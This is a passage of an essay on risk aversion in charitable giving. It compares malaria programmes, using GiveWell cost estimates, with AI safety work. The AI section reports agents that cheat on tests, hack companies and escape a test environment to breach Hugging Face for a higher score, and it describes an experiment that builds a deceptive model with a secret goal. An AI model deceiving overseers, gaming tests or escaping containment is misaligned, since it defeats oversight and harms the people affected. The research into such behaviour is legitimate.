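Ruth might dislike guesswork more than she dislikes long odds. Charities have tested mosquito nets in trials, while estimates of what a year of AI safety research achieves are mostly guesses. An ambiguity-averse person prefers known probabilities to unknown ones. Offered $100 for drawing a red ball, many people would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. They usually still prefer the first urn if black wins instead, even though red and black can't both be less likely than 50% in the second.

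Greaves and colleagues think this preference can also make people do worse jointly. Suppose Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball drawn from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball drawn from hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and 11 with the unknown one. Each has a 50% chance of winning with the known urn, and thinks her chance with the unknown urn is somewhere between 40% and 60%. If they judge every bet by its worst case, they value the known urn at 5 lives and the unknown urn at 4.4, so both choose the known urn. Only one ball is drawn from each urn, so exactly one of them wins, and they save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have saved 11.

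However, ambiguity aversion doesn't have to violate stochastic dominance, so the case against it is weaker. But it isn't obvious that ambiguity aversion favours work on poverty. We know fairly well how many deaths mosquito nets prevent over the next few years, but not how saving those lives will affect later generations. Greaves and colleagues point out that these later effects may be at least as ambiguous as the effects of trying to prevent extinction. Ruth can therefore appeal to ambiguity aversion only if she cares mainly about effects that trials can measure.

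### Wanting one's own life to matter

People often keep their preference for surer help even after hearing these arguments. Greaves and colleagues suspect that many do so because they want their lives to be meaningful. If Ruth's donations save several children, she will have done something significant with her life. If Karl spends thirty years on AI safety and his work turns out to have made no difference, he may feel he sacrificed them for nothing.

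This makes the preference easy to understand, but Greaves and colleagues doubt that it is coherent in someone whose life is supposed to get its meaning from benevolence. They compare it to the case of Jacinta, who sees a drowning child and jumps in before a better rescuer can, because she wants to be the one who saves the child. It would be strange for her to think that this makes her life more benevolent and therefore more meaningful.

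They don't claim that benevolence is all that matters, and it matters less in some choices than in others. Karl will live through those thirty years himself, so he may reasonably want work whose results he can see. That reason is weaker when he is deciding where to donate $1,000, because donating takes up little of his life and almost entirely affects other people.

Clatterbuck offers a broader defence, though she doesn't think any part of it is conclusive. She points out that people usually know much more about the difference they make than about the total value of the world, so caution about that difference might be a useful rule of thumb. Parents who look after their own children follow a similar rule, and it often works well because they know what their children need. But she accepts that such rules can fail, and that this one may not be better than the alternatives.

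She also thinks difference-making could be valuable in itself. People judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely by luck, which suggests that they care about what an action caused as well as how risky it was. Perhaps they should give extra credit for good results too. This may be a reason to admire Ruth more if her gift saves a child, but it's less clear why the child should want Ruth to choose a charity on that basis.

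Clatterbuck suggests that preferring help that is likely to succeed need not be self-centred. Suppose a philanthropist called Jane moves millions of dollars from feeding malnourished children to improving conditions on insect farms. She thinks there is only a 1% chance that insects can feel anything, but there are so many of them that the expected benefit is greater. Other people may object that she has almost certainly wasted the money, even though this doesn't make their own lives less meaningful. Similarly, it would be tragic if humanity devoted all its resources to preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen.

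If what matters is the difference a whole community makes, though, the argument gives Karl less reason to stop. A community can support many projects that are each unlikely to succeed and still be fairly sure that some will. It can also put some of its money into safe projects, so one person's risky work needn't make its overall efforts very risky.

Another way to defend Karl's work is to count any reduction in risk as a difference, even if no catastrophe would have happened. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* raises this possibility, though two of its three models of difference-making risk aversion give credit only for preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred. If any reduction counts, Karl could be fairly confident of making a difference. But this wouldn't reassure someone who wants to be sure of helping people, since lowering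 the risk helps them only if it prevents a catastrophe.

### Revised versions of the view

Caution about one's own effect could also stop people from doing anything. *Better difference-making views* gives an example in which acting and doing nothing are equally likely to lead to a tornado, but never in the same circumstances. A person who acts would either prevent a tornado or cause one, with equal probability. Someone who is cautious about their own effect will dislike this gamble and do nothing, although the chance of a tornado is the same either way. Most actions have unpredictable side effects, including Ruth's gift to a malaria charity. Applying her caution consistently might require her to keep the money.

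The post proposes several changes to the view, one of which is to give less than proportional weight to large losses as well as large gains. The tornado a person might cause then counts exactly as much as the one they might prevent, so they are free to act. But this doesn't solve the problem with the coin toss. If the donor weighs lives with the arctangent, a function that levels off towards a maximum, saving 10 people counts for 94% of the maximum. B has only a 50% chance of saving anyone, so it can never count for more than half the maximum, and she will choose A however many people B would save.

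Another proposal does deal with the coin toss. The donor lists each option's possible results from worst to best, ignoring which side of the coin leads to which, and then compares the lists. Doing nothing leaves 0 or 10 survivors, A leaves 10 or 20, and B leaves 10 or 20 + x. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 to both the worst and the best result, while B adds 10 to the worst and 10 + x to the best, so she chooses B. But this gives up much of the view's appeal, because she no longer measures the difference she would make in any particular situation. Rio and Renzo would also still choose Safe, since it adds 2 − x for certain, while Risky adds either nothing or 4.

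The donor could also compare every option with every other, instead of always using inaction as the baseline. Suppose she can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The expected values are equal. But if she uses the gamble as her baseline, choosing the sure thing carries a one-in-a-million risk of saving 999,999 fewer people, which a cautious person will weigh heavily. According to the post, this method can favour long shots even more strongly than expected value does, so it's little use to someone looking for a reason to avoid them.

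### Ignoring very small chances

Evie might instead ignore any chance below a certain limit. Philosophers often motivate such rules with a problem called Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic to kill a trillion trillion trillion people in another universe unless Karl hands over his wallet. Karl thinks there is only one chance in a trillion trillion that the threat is real. The expected number of deaths is still a trillion, so maximising expected value seems to require him to pay. He could refuse if he found larger threats proportionately less believable. Otherwise, the mugger can overcome any doubt by naming a bigger number.

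The rule is hard to state precisely. A person who ignores every improbable outcome can end up ignoring everything, since any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. For example, a 30% chance of rain is made up of countless tiny chances of particular amounts of rain. Tail discounting avoids this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring both ends. But the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, that someone who uses tail discounting can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

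Small chances also add up. Someone who keeps turning down the same small chance of an enormous benefit will almost certainly miss it in the long run. Pruss (2022) considers this the biggest objection to ignoring small chances, and suggests applying that rule to a person's whole policy instead of to each decision. Karl would then have to consider the chance that his entire career makes the difference, which is larger than the chance for any one day's work but could still fall below the limit.

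Kosonen (2023) thinks that ignoring small chances wouldn't undermine longtermism, the view that what matters most morally is how our actions affect the far future. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, she considers the argument that any one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is too small to count. She replies with a case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent chance of one in 100,000. If every operator fires, the chance of stopping the asteroid is more than 99.99%, but nobody fires if they all ignore chances that small.

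Each operator controls only one system, and firing it will almost certainly achieve nothing, as a defender of the rule could point out. But if every operator follows the rule, nobody fires, and the Earth is destroyed by an asteroid they could almost certainly have stopped together. Someone who wants to prevent this has to consider what the operators can do as a group, and Karl and his colleagues in AI safety could be in a similar position. However, the example only helps Karl if the whole field has a reasonable chance of success, which the example simply assumes for the operators.

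Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to reject the usual longtermist projects without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. In the invented example, Karl's $5,000 had a better chance of making the difference than an average vote in the 2008 US presidential election, so a minimum probability that excluded his donation would also exclude the vote. Evie's chance of one in a trillion trillion is far smaller than either. Kokotajlo also thinks it would be naive to insist on putting extinction prevention first even if its chance of success were one in a quadrillion, the figure in Pettigrew's example.

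### When caution about the world favours extinction

If Ruth decided to be cautious about the world instead of her own effect, she might join Karl, provided that extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that a long future full of suffering would be worse, so a cautious person might prefer humanity to end.

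He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose a birdwatcher called Sheila can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, an average of 50. If she is moderately cautious, the theory reduces the chance of the better result by raising it to a power, such as 1.5. Her chance of one half then counts as about 0.35, so the gamble is worth about 35 species to her, and she chooses the certain 49.

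Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures. He measures their value in years of extremely happy human life, with a year of extreme misery counting as minus one.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 100 billion | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10 billion billion | 1 in 10 million |

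Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three futures become more likely in proportion. The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so it gains far more probability. The expected value of the donation is about a billion years of very happy life.

For a donor as cautious as Sheila, the one-in-100,000 chance of the happy future counts as about one in 32 million, and the one-in-10-million chance of the miserable future counts as about one in 7 million. The miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, so making both more likely seems bad overall. Under the theory, supporting a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity is therefore better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than supporting a charity that prevents extinction.

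Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that one of the premises must be wrong, and he is agnostic himself. At this level of caution, his conclusion holds whatever the probability of extinction is, but it depends on other guesses. Preventing extinction would again be the better choice if the long happy future were three times as valuable, if the miserable one had a probability of one in 25 million, or if the charity improved the future enough as well as making it more likely to exist. A more cautious donor would need larger changes to prefer it. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the chance of a billion miserable years is one in 10 million or one in 25 million.

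Pettigrew also argues that people who are not cautious should still choose cautiously on behalf of others. In his example, a mountaineer leads a group of eight who are roped together, and she can't consult them before a dangerous climb. Five would accept the risk and three would not. He thinks she should give extra weight to the more cautious members and turn back. If most people are risk-averse, and future people will be too, a donor choosing for them should perhaps use their attitudes to risk.

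Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler idea, that we shouldn't expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent, better explains why many people would want the leader to turn back. They claim only that cases like this one don't show that cautious attitudes deserve extra weight, not that we really have such a duty. They add that future people's attitudes to risk are a poor guide when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a couple can have a child now who will face an uncertain life and grow up cautious, or wait and have a different child who will have a secure life and grow up to love risk. The cautious child would have preferred the secure life and the adventurous child the uncertain one, so whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have made the other choice.

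Their strongest reply is that, however cautious someone is, it is better to make a miserable future less likely by making a happy or mediocre future more likely than by making extinction more likely. So a person who fears a miserable future should first look for ways to prevent it directly, for instance by opposing permanent dictatorship or factory farming. Trying to hasten extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. Almost nobody would agree to it, so it would probably involve violence or war, and some people might survive in terrible conditions.

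Buchak drew a different conclusion from her theory in a 2019 lecture. According to Pettigrew, she argued that we should prioritise spending a limited sum on preventing extinction, then on the health of people alive today, and then on improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future. Caution about the world therefore doesn't clearly favour either Ruth or Karl. It does give Karl a reason to prefer work that would also make a miserable future less likely, such as stopping a small group from using AI to seize power permanently.

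## What one person can change about extreme poverty

Ruth prefers to help in ways that are likely to succeed, and giving to the poor seems to be one of them. She can't end extreme poverty, but her $5,000 can still help someone because relief from poverty and disease is largely a separable good. How confident she can be of saving a life depends on the steps between her donation and a child who needs medicine.

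### From $3,000 to one life

GiveWell (2024) traced what a $3,000 donation to Malaria Consortium would do in Nigeria. The charity delivers preventive medicine to young children in the months when malaria spreads fastest.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Monthly courses of medicine delivered, at $1.37 each | 2,189 |
| Children under five protected for the season, at 4.4 courses each | 498 |
| Malaria deaths expected in a year without the medicine, among these children and older ones nearby | 4.1 |
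| Deaths expected in the high season (about 70% of the year's total) | 2.9 |
| Deaths prevented (46% of those in the high season) | 1.3 |
| Deaths prevented after allowing for how other funders react | 1.0 |

The estimate includes older children because protecting the youngest slows the spread of malaria to everyone else. The last row accounts for replaceability. GiveWell expects other funders to respond to the gift by moving some of their money from malaria medicine to other programmes, so it credits the donor with saving one life instead of 1.3.

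At this rate, Ruth's $5,000 would protect about 830 children and save 1.7 lives on average, though she will never know whose. Most of the children would have survived without the medicine, and a few may die despite it. Her donation would lower each child's chance of dying that year by roughly one in 500.

Ruth might therefore save nobody. If the medicine has an independent one-in-500 chance of saving each of the 830 children, there is about a 19% chance that it saves none of them. A donor who gives $3,000 has about a 37% chance of saving nobody. Real risks aren't independent, because malaria is worse in some years than in others, and this makes it more likely both that Ruth saves nobody and that she saves several children.

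Ruth's odds are still far better than Karl's, and her gift does other good too. The medicine prevents many infections that wouldn't have killed anyone but could have caused anaemia or lasting brain damage. Some evidence suggests that children who avoid malaria earn more as adults. GiveWell attributes 20–35% of the programme's total benefits in Nigeria to these later earnings.

### What trials can and can't measure

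A randomised trial is a good way to measure a counterfactual difference, because researchers use chance to decide who gets a treatment, and the people who don't get it show roughly what would have happened without it. GiveWell took its figure of 46% from academic studies of the malaria medicine. In *Our Top Charities*, GiveWell calls the evidence for mosquito nets "exceptionally strong", because many high-quality studies have found that they work. Eleven large trials of vitamin A supplements suggest that the supplements reduce child deaths by about 20%, although GiveWell thinks the case for them is less straightforward than that result implies.

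A trial can show what percentage of deaths a medicine prevents, but a donor also needs to know how many children would die without it in the place where the money goes. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Renewals in Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Chad and Togo* (2024) describes its estimate of malaria deaths in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, as particularly uncertain, and says its results are highly sensitive to this figure. If only half as many children would have died without the medicine as estimated, the medicine prevents half as many deaths, and the cost of saving a life rises from $3,000 to $6,000. The adjustment for other funders also depends on a judgement about how they will behave.

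GiveWell reports in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* that it had inconsistently counted increases in later income as anything from 10% to 40% of the benefits of preventive health programmes, and has since narrowed the range to 20% to 30%. It also corrected some implausible assumptions about indirect deaths, in which malaria weakens a child who then dies of something else. Ruth can be confident that the medicine works, but much less confident that saving a life costs $3,000 rather than $2,000 or $6,000.

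Cash transfers need less modelling because the money itself is the benefit. If a charity sends Ruth's dollar to someone living on $2 a day, that person's income for the day rises by half. 80,000 Hours calculates that someone on the US poverty line is about 20 times richer than the world's poorest people. It argues that money therefore does about 20 times as much good for the poorest, since happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income.

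Comparing higher incomes with saved lives is harder. 80,000 Hours cites a 2018 GiveWell estimate that cash transfers costing $11,300 did as much good as preventing one young child's death. The most cost-effective health programme, which treated children for parasitic worms, did the same good for $900. Both figures are out of date, and much of the case for deworming rests on uncertain long-term effects. The comparison also depends on how much extra income is worth as much as a child's life, which no trial can determine.

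### Why published figures differ

80,000 Hours writes that $3,000 can save a child's life, while the philosopher Christopher Freiman uses $5,000 in an example. Both figures can be right because the cost depends on the programme and the place. In January 2025, GiveWell put the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,500 for both malaria medicine and a programme that pays parents in northern Nigeria to have their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 for mosquito nets.

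Costs vary even more within a single programme. Saving a life with malaria medicine costs between $2,000 and $7,000 depending on the location, according to GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention*. GiveWell estimated that a 2020 grant for the same medicine in Chad cost $8,000 per life saved. The $3,000 example from Nigeria may have been better value than the average grant, and GiveWell generally expects the cost of saving a life to rise.

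Much lower figures for the cost of saving a life are usually the price of a single item. Writing about cuts in American aid, the journalist Nicholas Kristof asks why anyone would begrudge a $2 net to save a child's life (*Global aid*). A net may cost that little, but it takes hundreds of nets to prevent one death. In 2026, GiveWell and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving paid $276 million towards 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, half of these nets would have reached people anyway, and the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths. That is one death prevented for about every 690 additional nets.

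Dividing $276 million by 67,000 gives about $4,100 per death prevented. The figure would be higher if it included other organisations' spending on the same campaign. The grant covers only about 30% of the cost of distributing the nets, and GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* names the Global Fund, an international health financier, as the likely source of most of the rest.

GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in 2025 and expects that money to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. This slightly overstates the cost of saving a life, because some of the money paid for programmes that mainly improve health or income.

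### What new money does to the price

These figures are averages over grants that GiveWell has already made, but Ruth wants to know what her own $5,000 will add. GiveWell sets a minimum level of cost-effectiveness and tries to fund everything above it. If it succeeds, the best programmes get their money with or without Ruth, and her gift pays for something close to the minimum. Suppose a grant near the minimum does half as much good per dollar as the average grant. If the average grant saves a life for every $4,000, Ruth's gift saves lives at a rate of one per $8,000.

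GiveWell this year lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness for grants from eight times its benchmark to six, which allows it to pay up to a third more for the same amount of good (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). It expects the change to add about $90 million in grants that it might not otherwise have made. Most of the programmes it funds are still well above the minimum.

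Coefficient Giving, a much larger donor, has made a similar change. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It also doubled the most it will pay for a year of healthy life, from $50 to $100. It would now pay up to $6,000, rather than $3,000, to save a child who would otherwise lose 60 healthy years. Coefficient Giving accepts that an extra dollar to GiveWell will do less good than in the past couple of years.

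Coefficient Giving expects much more money to arrive, since people who own shares in AI companies may soon give away tens of billions of dollars a year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, discusses this possibility in an interview by Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding between 2027 and 2032. As these donors fund the cheap opportunities, saving another life will cost more.

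If the cost of saving a child rose to $15,000, Ruth's $5,000 would save a third of a life on average, and there would be about a 72% chance that it saved nobody. This would still be a bargain by the standards of rich countries. According to 80,000 Hours, Britain's National Health Service and many US government agencies are willing to spend over $1 million to save a life. But someone who gives to health charities because they offer near-certainty would have less reason to do so, and a cause that looked slightly worse at $5,000 per life might look better at $15,000.

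For now, little has changed for someone giving thousands of dollars, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the EA Forum. The large grant for nets covers one country for three years, according to *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, so it doesn't mean that the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys the nets, has run out of uses for money. If Ruth expects prices to rise, she should give sooner. Coefficient Giving reaches the same conclusion about its own money, partly because charities need time to hire staff and expand before larger sums arrive. However, it warns that its forecast of new money depends on the value of some very volatile assets, and that the money may never come.

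### The aid cuts

Private donors are adding money as governments cut aid. 80,000 Hours puts official aid from wealthy donor countries in 2021 at $178.9 billion, and a broader measure that includes loans, investments and spending by many other countries at $434 billion. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) once handed out about $60 billion, roughly a quarter of the world's foreign aid, according to Hindustan Times' *How many people are dying as a result of USAID’s demise?*. The Trump administration began to dismantle the agency in January 2025.

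Elon Musk, who helped to close USAID, says that no one has died as a result. At the other extreme, a paper in the *Lancet* in July 2025 forecast 14 million deaths by 2030. For the paper, Daniella Medeiros Cavalcanti and her colleagues compared countries that had received different amounts of USAID money per person between 2001 and 2021. They found that death rates had fallen faster in countries that received more, and projected this relationship forward.

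The Hindustan Times article gives two reasons to think that the forecast of 14 million is too high. The poorest countries received the most aid and also saw the biggest falls in mortality, and aid officials tend to favour countries with good health systems, which save lives whoever pays for them. The researchers took account of national income, but that doesn't fully separate the effect of the aid from these other causes. The forecast also assumed that everything USAID funded would end, but other parts of the US government have kept much of it going.

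But Musk's figure of zero is no more believable. In Malawi, most maternity clinics stayed open, but the company that provided ambulances for remote villages closed. A 25-year-old woman called Prudence died there in labour. Health workers said that she and nine other mothers who died in the first months of 2025 would have reached a clinic if there had been transport. Kristof cites a Boston University researcher's estimate of more than 750,000 deaths worldwide so far, and a *Lancet* forecast of 9.4 million by 2030 at present rates. The cuts also reduced funding for the health surveys that would help researchers count the deaths.

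The decline extends beyond one agency. Global health aid reached $80.3 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic and may fall to $36.2 billion by 2030, according to *An Emergency in Global Health*, an article on Peter Singer's website. When governments withdraw, they leave cheap ways of saving lives unfunded. This makes Ruth's gift more valuable, though new private money is having the opposite effect. About $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half of 2026 filled such gaps in family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention. But all the money GiveWell directed in 2025 was less than 1% of what USAID used to spend in a year.

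### Where poverty is lumpy

Even nets are not a fully separable good. GiveWell expects its grant to the Congo to pay for mass campaigns in roughly 16 provinces that would otherwise have none. If most of the 46 million additional nets go to these provinces, each campaign needs nearly 3 million. Ruth's $5,000 buys about 830 nets at $6 each, so it is very unlikely to determine whether a province has a campaign. As with Kagan's chickens, a small chance of triggering something large can be worth as much on average as a certain small benefit. The charity can also put any leftover money towards its next campaign.

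Other parts of the problem are much harder to change a little at a time. The World Bank credits growth in East and South Asia with most of the fall in extreme poverty. That growth raised incomes gradually, but governments make many of the decisions that help or hinder growth, and a single donor seldom changes any of them, or the rules on trade and migration. Suppose a rich country is considering a visa scheme that would let 10,000 people who earn $1,000 a year take jobs that pay $10,000. Their incomes would rise by $90 million a year in total if the law passed, but not at all if it failed by one vote. If Ruth gives her $5,000 as cash transfers, it raises incomes by at most about $5,000 straight away. If she gives it to the campaign for the law, it will probably achieve nothing but has a small chance of achieving far more.

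### The institutional critique and the reply

Some critics think effective altruists pay too little attention to changes like these. Their argument, known as the institutional critique, is that charity relieves the symptoms of poverty but leaves its political and economic causes in place. In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, Freiman (2025) attributes versions of it to Lisa Herzog, Brian Leiter, Judith Lichtenberg and Amia Srinivasan, among others. Herzog, for example, thinks one of our greatest responsibilities is to try to change the structures of a capitalism that has run wild.

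On an extreme version of this view, people should spend all their charitable resources on root causes. That would rule out using them to free a wrongly convicted prisoner, since doing so doesn't reform the courts. Freiman knows of nobody who holds this version. On the moderate version, people should spend at least some of their resources on root causes, and Freiman rejects that too.

Freiman imagines a lake where hundreds of children are drowning. The town is building a fence to keep children out, and a volunteer can either help build it or work as a lifeguard. One more builder won't affect whether the fence gets finished, because there will be either more than enough builders or too few, but a lifeguard will save several children. Freiman concludes that volunteers should spend all their time as lifeguards. In his view, giving to an effective charity is like being a lifeguard, while joining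 a large political movement is usually like being one more builder.

The example leaves out the possibility that the fence is exactly one builder short. Suppose the fence would save 1,000 children and a lifeguard would save five. If an extra builder has a 1% chance of being the one needed to finish the fence, building saves ten children on average and is the better choice. At 0.1%, it saves only one. Freiman's conclusion follows if the chance is zero or small enough, but the chance varies between real campaigns. He accepts that political action is sometimes the best thing an individual can do, and argues that effective altruism already recommends it in those cases.

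Leiter objects to judging one person's contribution in isolation. He suspects that if everyone who follows Singer gave their money and effort to radical political reform, they would do far more good than they do by donating. He argues that the system will never change if each of them reasons that one person's contribution to reform is negligible. Freiman answers that what a person should do depends on what others are doing, so someone who finds nobody else working on the fence should save the children in the water.

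This is a good answer for someone acting alone, but effective altruists often have other options. Coefficient Giving can pay for an entire campaign, so it can consider what the campaign would achieve rather than what one more supporter would add. Smaller donors can pool their money or promise to give only if enough others join. Alexander Dietz, whose objection Freiman also rejects, worries that people who each try to do the most good they can will fail to coordinate on joint projects that would do more. Rio and Renzo made a similar mistake when they both chose Safe, although they did so because they were cautious about their own effects.

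Donors have sometimes deliberately changed institutions. 80,000 Hours describes a campaign that spent about $85 million over ten years persuading hundreds of American and European companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. It has spared around a billion chickens from cages so far, at less than nine cents each. The campaign was unusually successful and was not about poverty, but it shows that donors need not assume campaigning is hopeless.

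Reformers also have to know which institutions to change, and in which direction. Leiter and Herzog blame capitalism for much of the world's suffering. Someone who thinks markets drove the growth in East and South Asia would campaign for nearly the opposite reforms, and at least one side would be funding reforms that make poverty worse. People who give nets to families disagree much less about whether they are helping.

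Ruth could also give her $5,000 to a campaign to restore American aid. If the campaign recovered 1% of USAID's old budget, that $600 million would exceed everything GiveWell directed in 2025. But her gift would almost certainly not change how Congress voted, so she would have to judge the campaign by its chance of success and by what other people were likely to contribute, as Karl does with AI safety. Work on poverty includes both separable and lumpy goods, so Ruth has to choose between them even before she considers AI.

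## What one person can change about the risk from AI

Karl has nothing like Ruth's mosquito nets to spend his money on. Almost anything he does about AI risk works only through other people's decisions, and nobody has run a trial to see how often it works. His friend can also point to three of the conditions that tend to make one person powerless: avoiding a catastrophe is a lumpy good, a few companies and governments make the most important decisions, and no company can achieve much by holding back alone.

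Events in 2026 showed how much power those few have. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its most advanced models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, like the countries in Barrett's examples. If Karl persuaded one company to stop while its rivals continued, the danger might arrive only slightly later and from a less careful developer.

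But some work on AI risk doesn't need everybody to hold back. Once somebody publishes a safety technique, every developer can copy it, so finding one is a best-shot problem, where one person's success can be enough. Getting developers to use it is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one that refuses might cause the catastrophe. So Karl's chance of making a difference depends on which kind of work he does and on what else has to happen before the risk falls.

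### Safety research

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an experiment that Evan Hubinger was working on at Anthropic in 2023. He wanted to create a version of the company's AI system, Claude, that would seem merely helpful while pursuing a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then test whether standard training methods removed the deception. Developers would know not to rely on those methods if it survived, and would have some reason for confidence if it didn't, although Hubinger pointed out that he might not have tried hard enough to make the system deceptive.

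A researcher who finds a safety flaw in an AI system lowers the risk only if the finding holds for more capable systems and developers act on it, even when the safer method is slower or more expensive. The flaw also has to be one that would have led to a catastrophe if left unfixed, and that nobody else would have found in time.

It may be hardest to know whether a result will hold for more capable systems. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a Google DeepMind safety researcher who says we can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

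Suppose Karl has a 10% chance of finding a useful technique during his career. If he does, there is a 30% chance that developers adopt it, a 20% chance that nobody else would have found it in time, and a one-in-10,000 chance that the world would have suffered a catastrophe without it. Multiplying these gives about one chance in 1.7 million that Karl prevents a catastrophe. All four figures are invented, but splitting the estimate into steps lets Karl and his friend see which step they disagree about.

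### Working inside a company or a government

Karl could also join an AI company and try to influence its decisions from inside. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his move from a grantmaker that funds AI safety to a job helping to design Claude's character. In a job like this, Karl would have to be better for safety than whoever would otherwise have been hired, and his managers would have to listen to him even when his advice was expensive to follow. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies want to make money and face pressure to develop the technology quickly, without fully accounting for the risks they impose on everyone else. Karl would also have to avoid helping the company build dangerous systems faster than he helped make them safe.

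Some people have decided that they can do more to reduce the risk by leaving their jobs in AI. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer who was helping Google develop chips that would make AI much faster and cheaper, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. If Google replaces him with someone equally good, his resignation will hardly delay the chips, but it could still do some good by influencing his colleagues or the public.

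A legislator can have far more influence than a voter. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI issued a warning, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They were responding to reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

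A law reduces the risk only if it requires something that would prevent harm and officials can tell whether companies are complying. Technical specialists can help here. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* recommends research on how to enforce limits on computing power and on how inspectors could examine an AI model without making it easier to steal. It argues that such work makes policies more feasible, and so more likely to be adopted. A good law in one state or country could still fail to prevent a catastrophe if the dangerous development happens elsewhere.

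### Public pressure

A person with no official position can sometimes reach decision-makers. According to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Congressman Greg Casar became concerned about existential risk after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington in autumn 2026 to meet one representative, about six came with urgent questions.

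The post attributes much of this interest to the Hugging Face breach and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. If Coxon's resignation caused much of that rise, one person had a remarkable effect. But the breach was still in the news, and we can't tell from Shor's figures how much each contributed.

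Public concern also has to affect what politicians do. In one poll, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted AI development to slow down or stop, and Shor found that 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. But even after the jump, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, so a politician who ignored it might lose few votes.

People pay attention when someone who builds AI systems calls them dangerous, which gives a specialist like Coxon an advantage that Karl might not have. An ordinary supporter can write to a representative or join a campaign, but is much less likely to change anyone's mind alone.

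### The letter from AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development across all the leading companies. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

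The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). akrolsmir's copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of them were anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224. By a rough count, 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

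By acting together, the signatories avoided some of the problems that each would have faced alone. An engineer who asks her own company to slow down is asking it to lose ground to its rivals, but if engineers at several rival companies ask for rules that apply to every company, none has to slow down first. Still, each signature was less than a thousandth of the total, and Amodei's probably counted for much more than an unknown engineer's.

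It is also unclear how far the employees changed their employers' minds. According to Axios, Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording. OpenAI paused some of its own training that summer, but Altman gave the Hugging Face breach as the reason.

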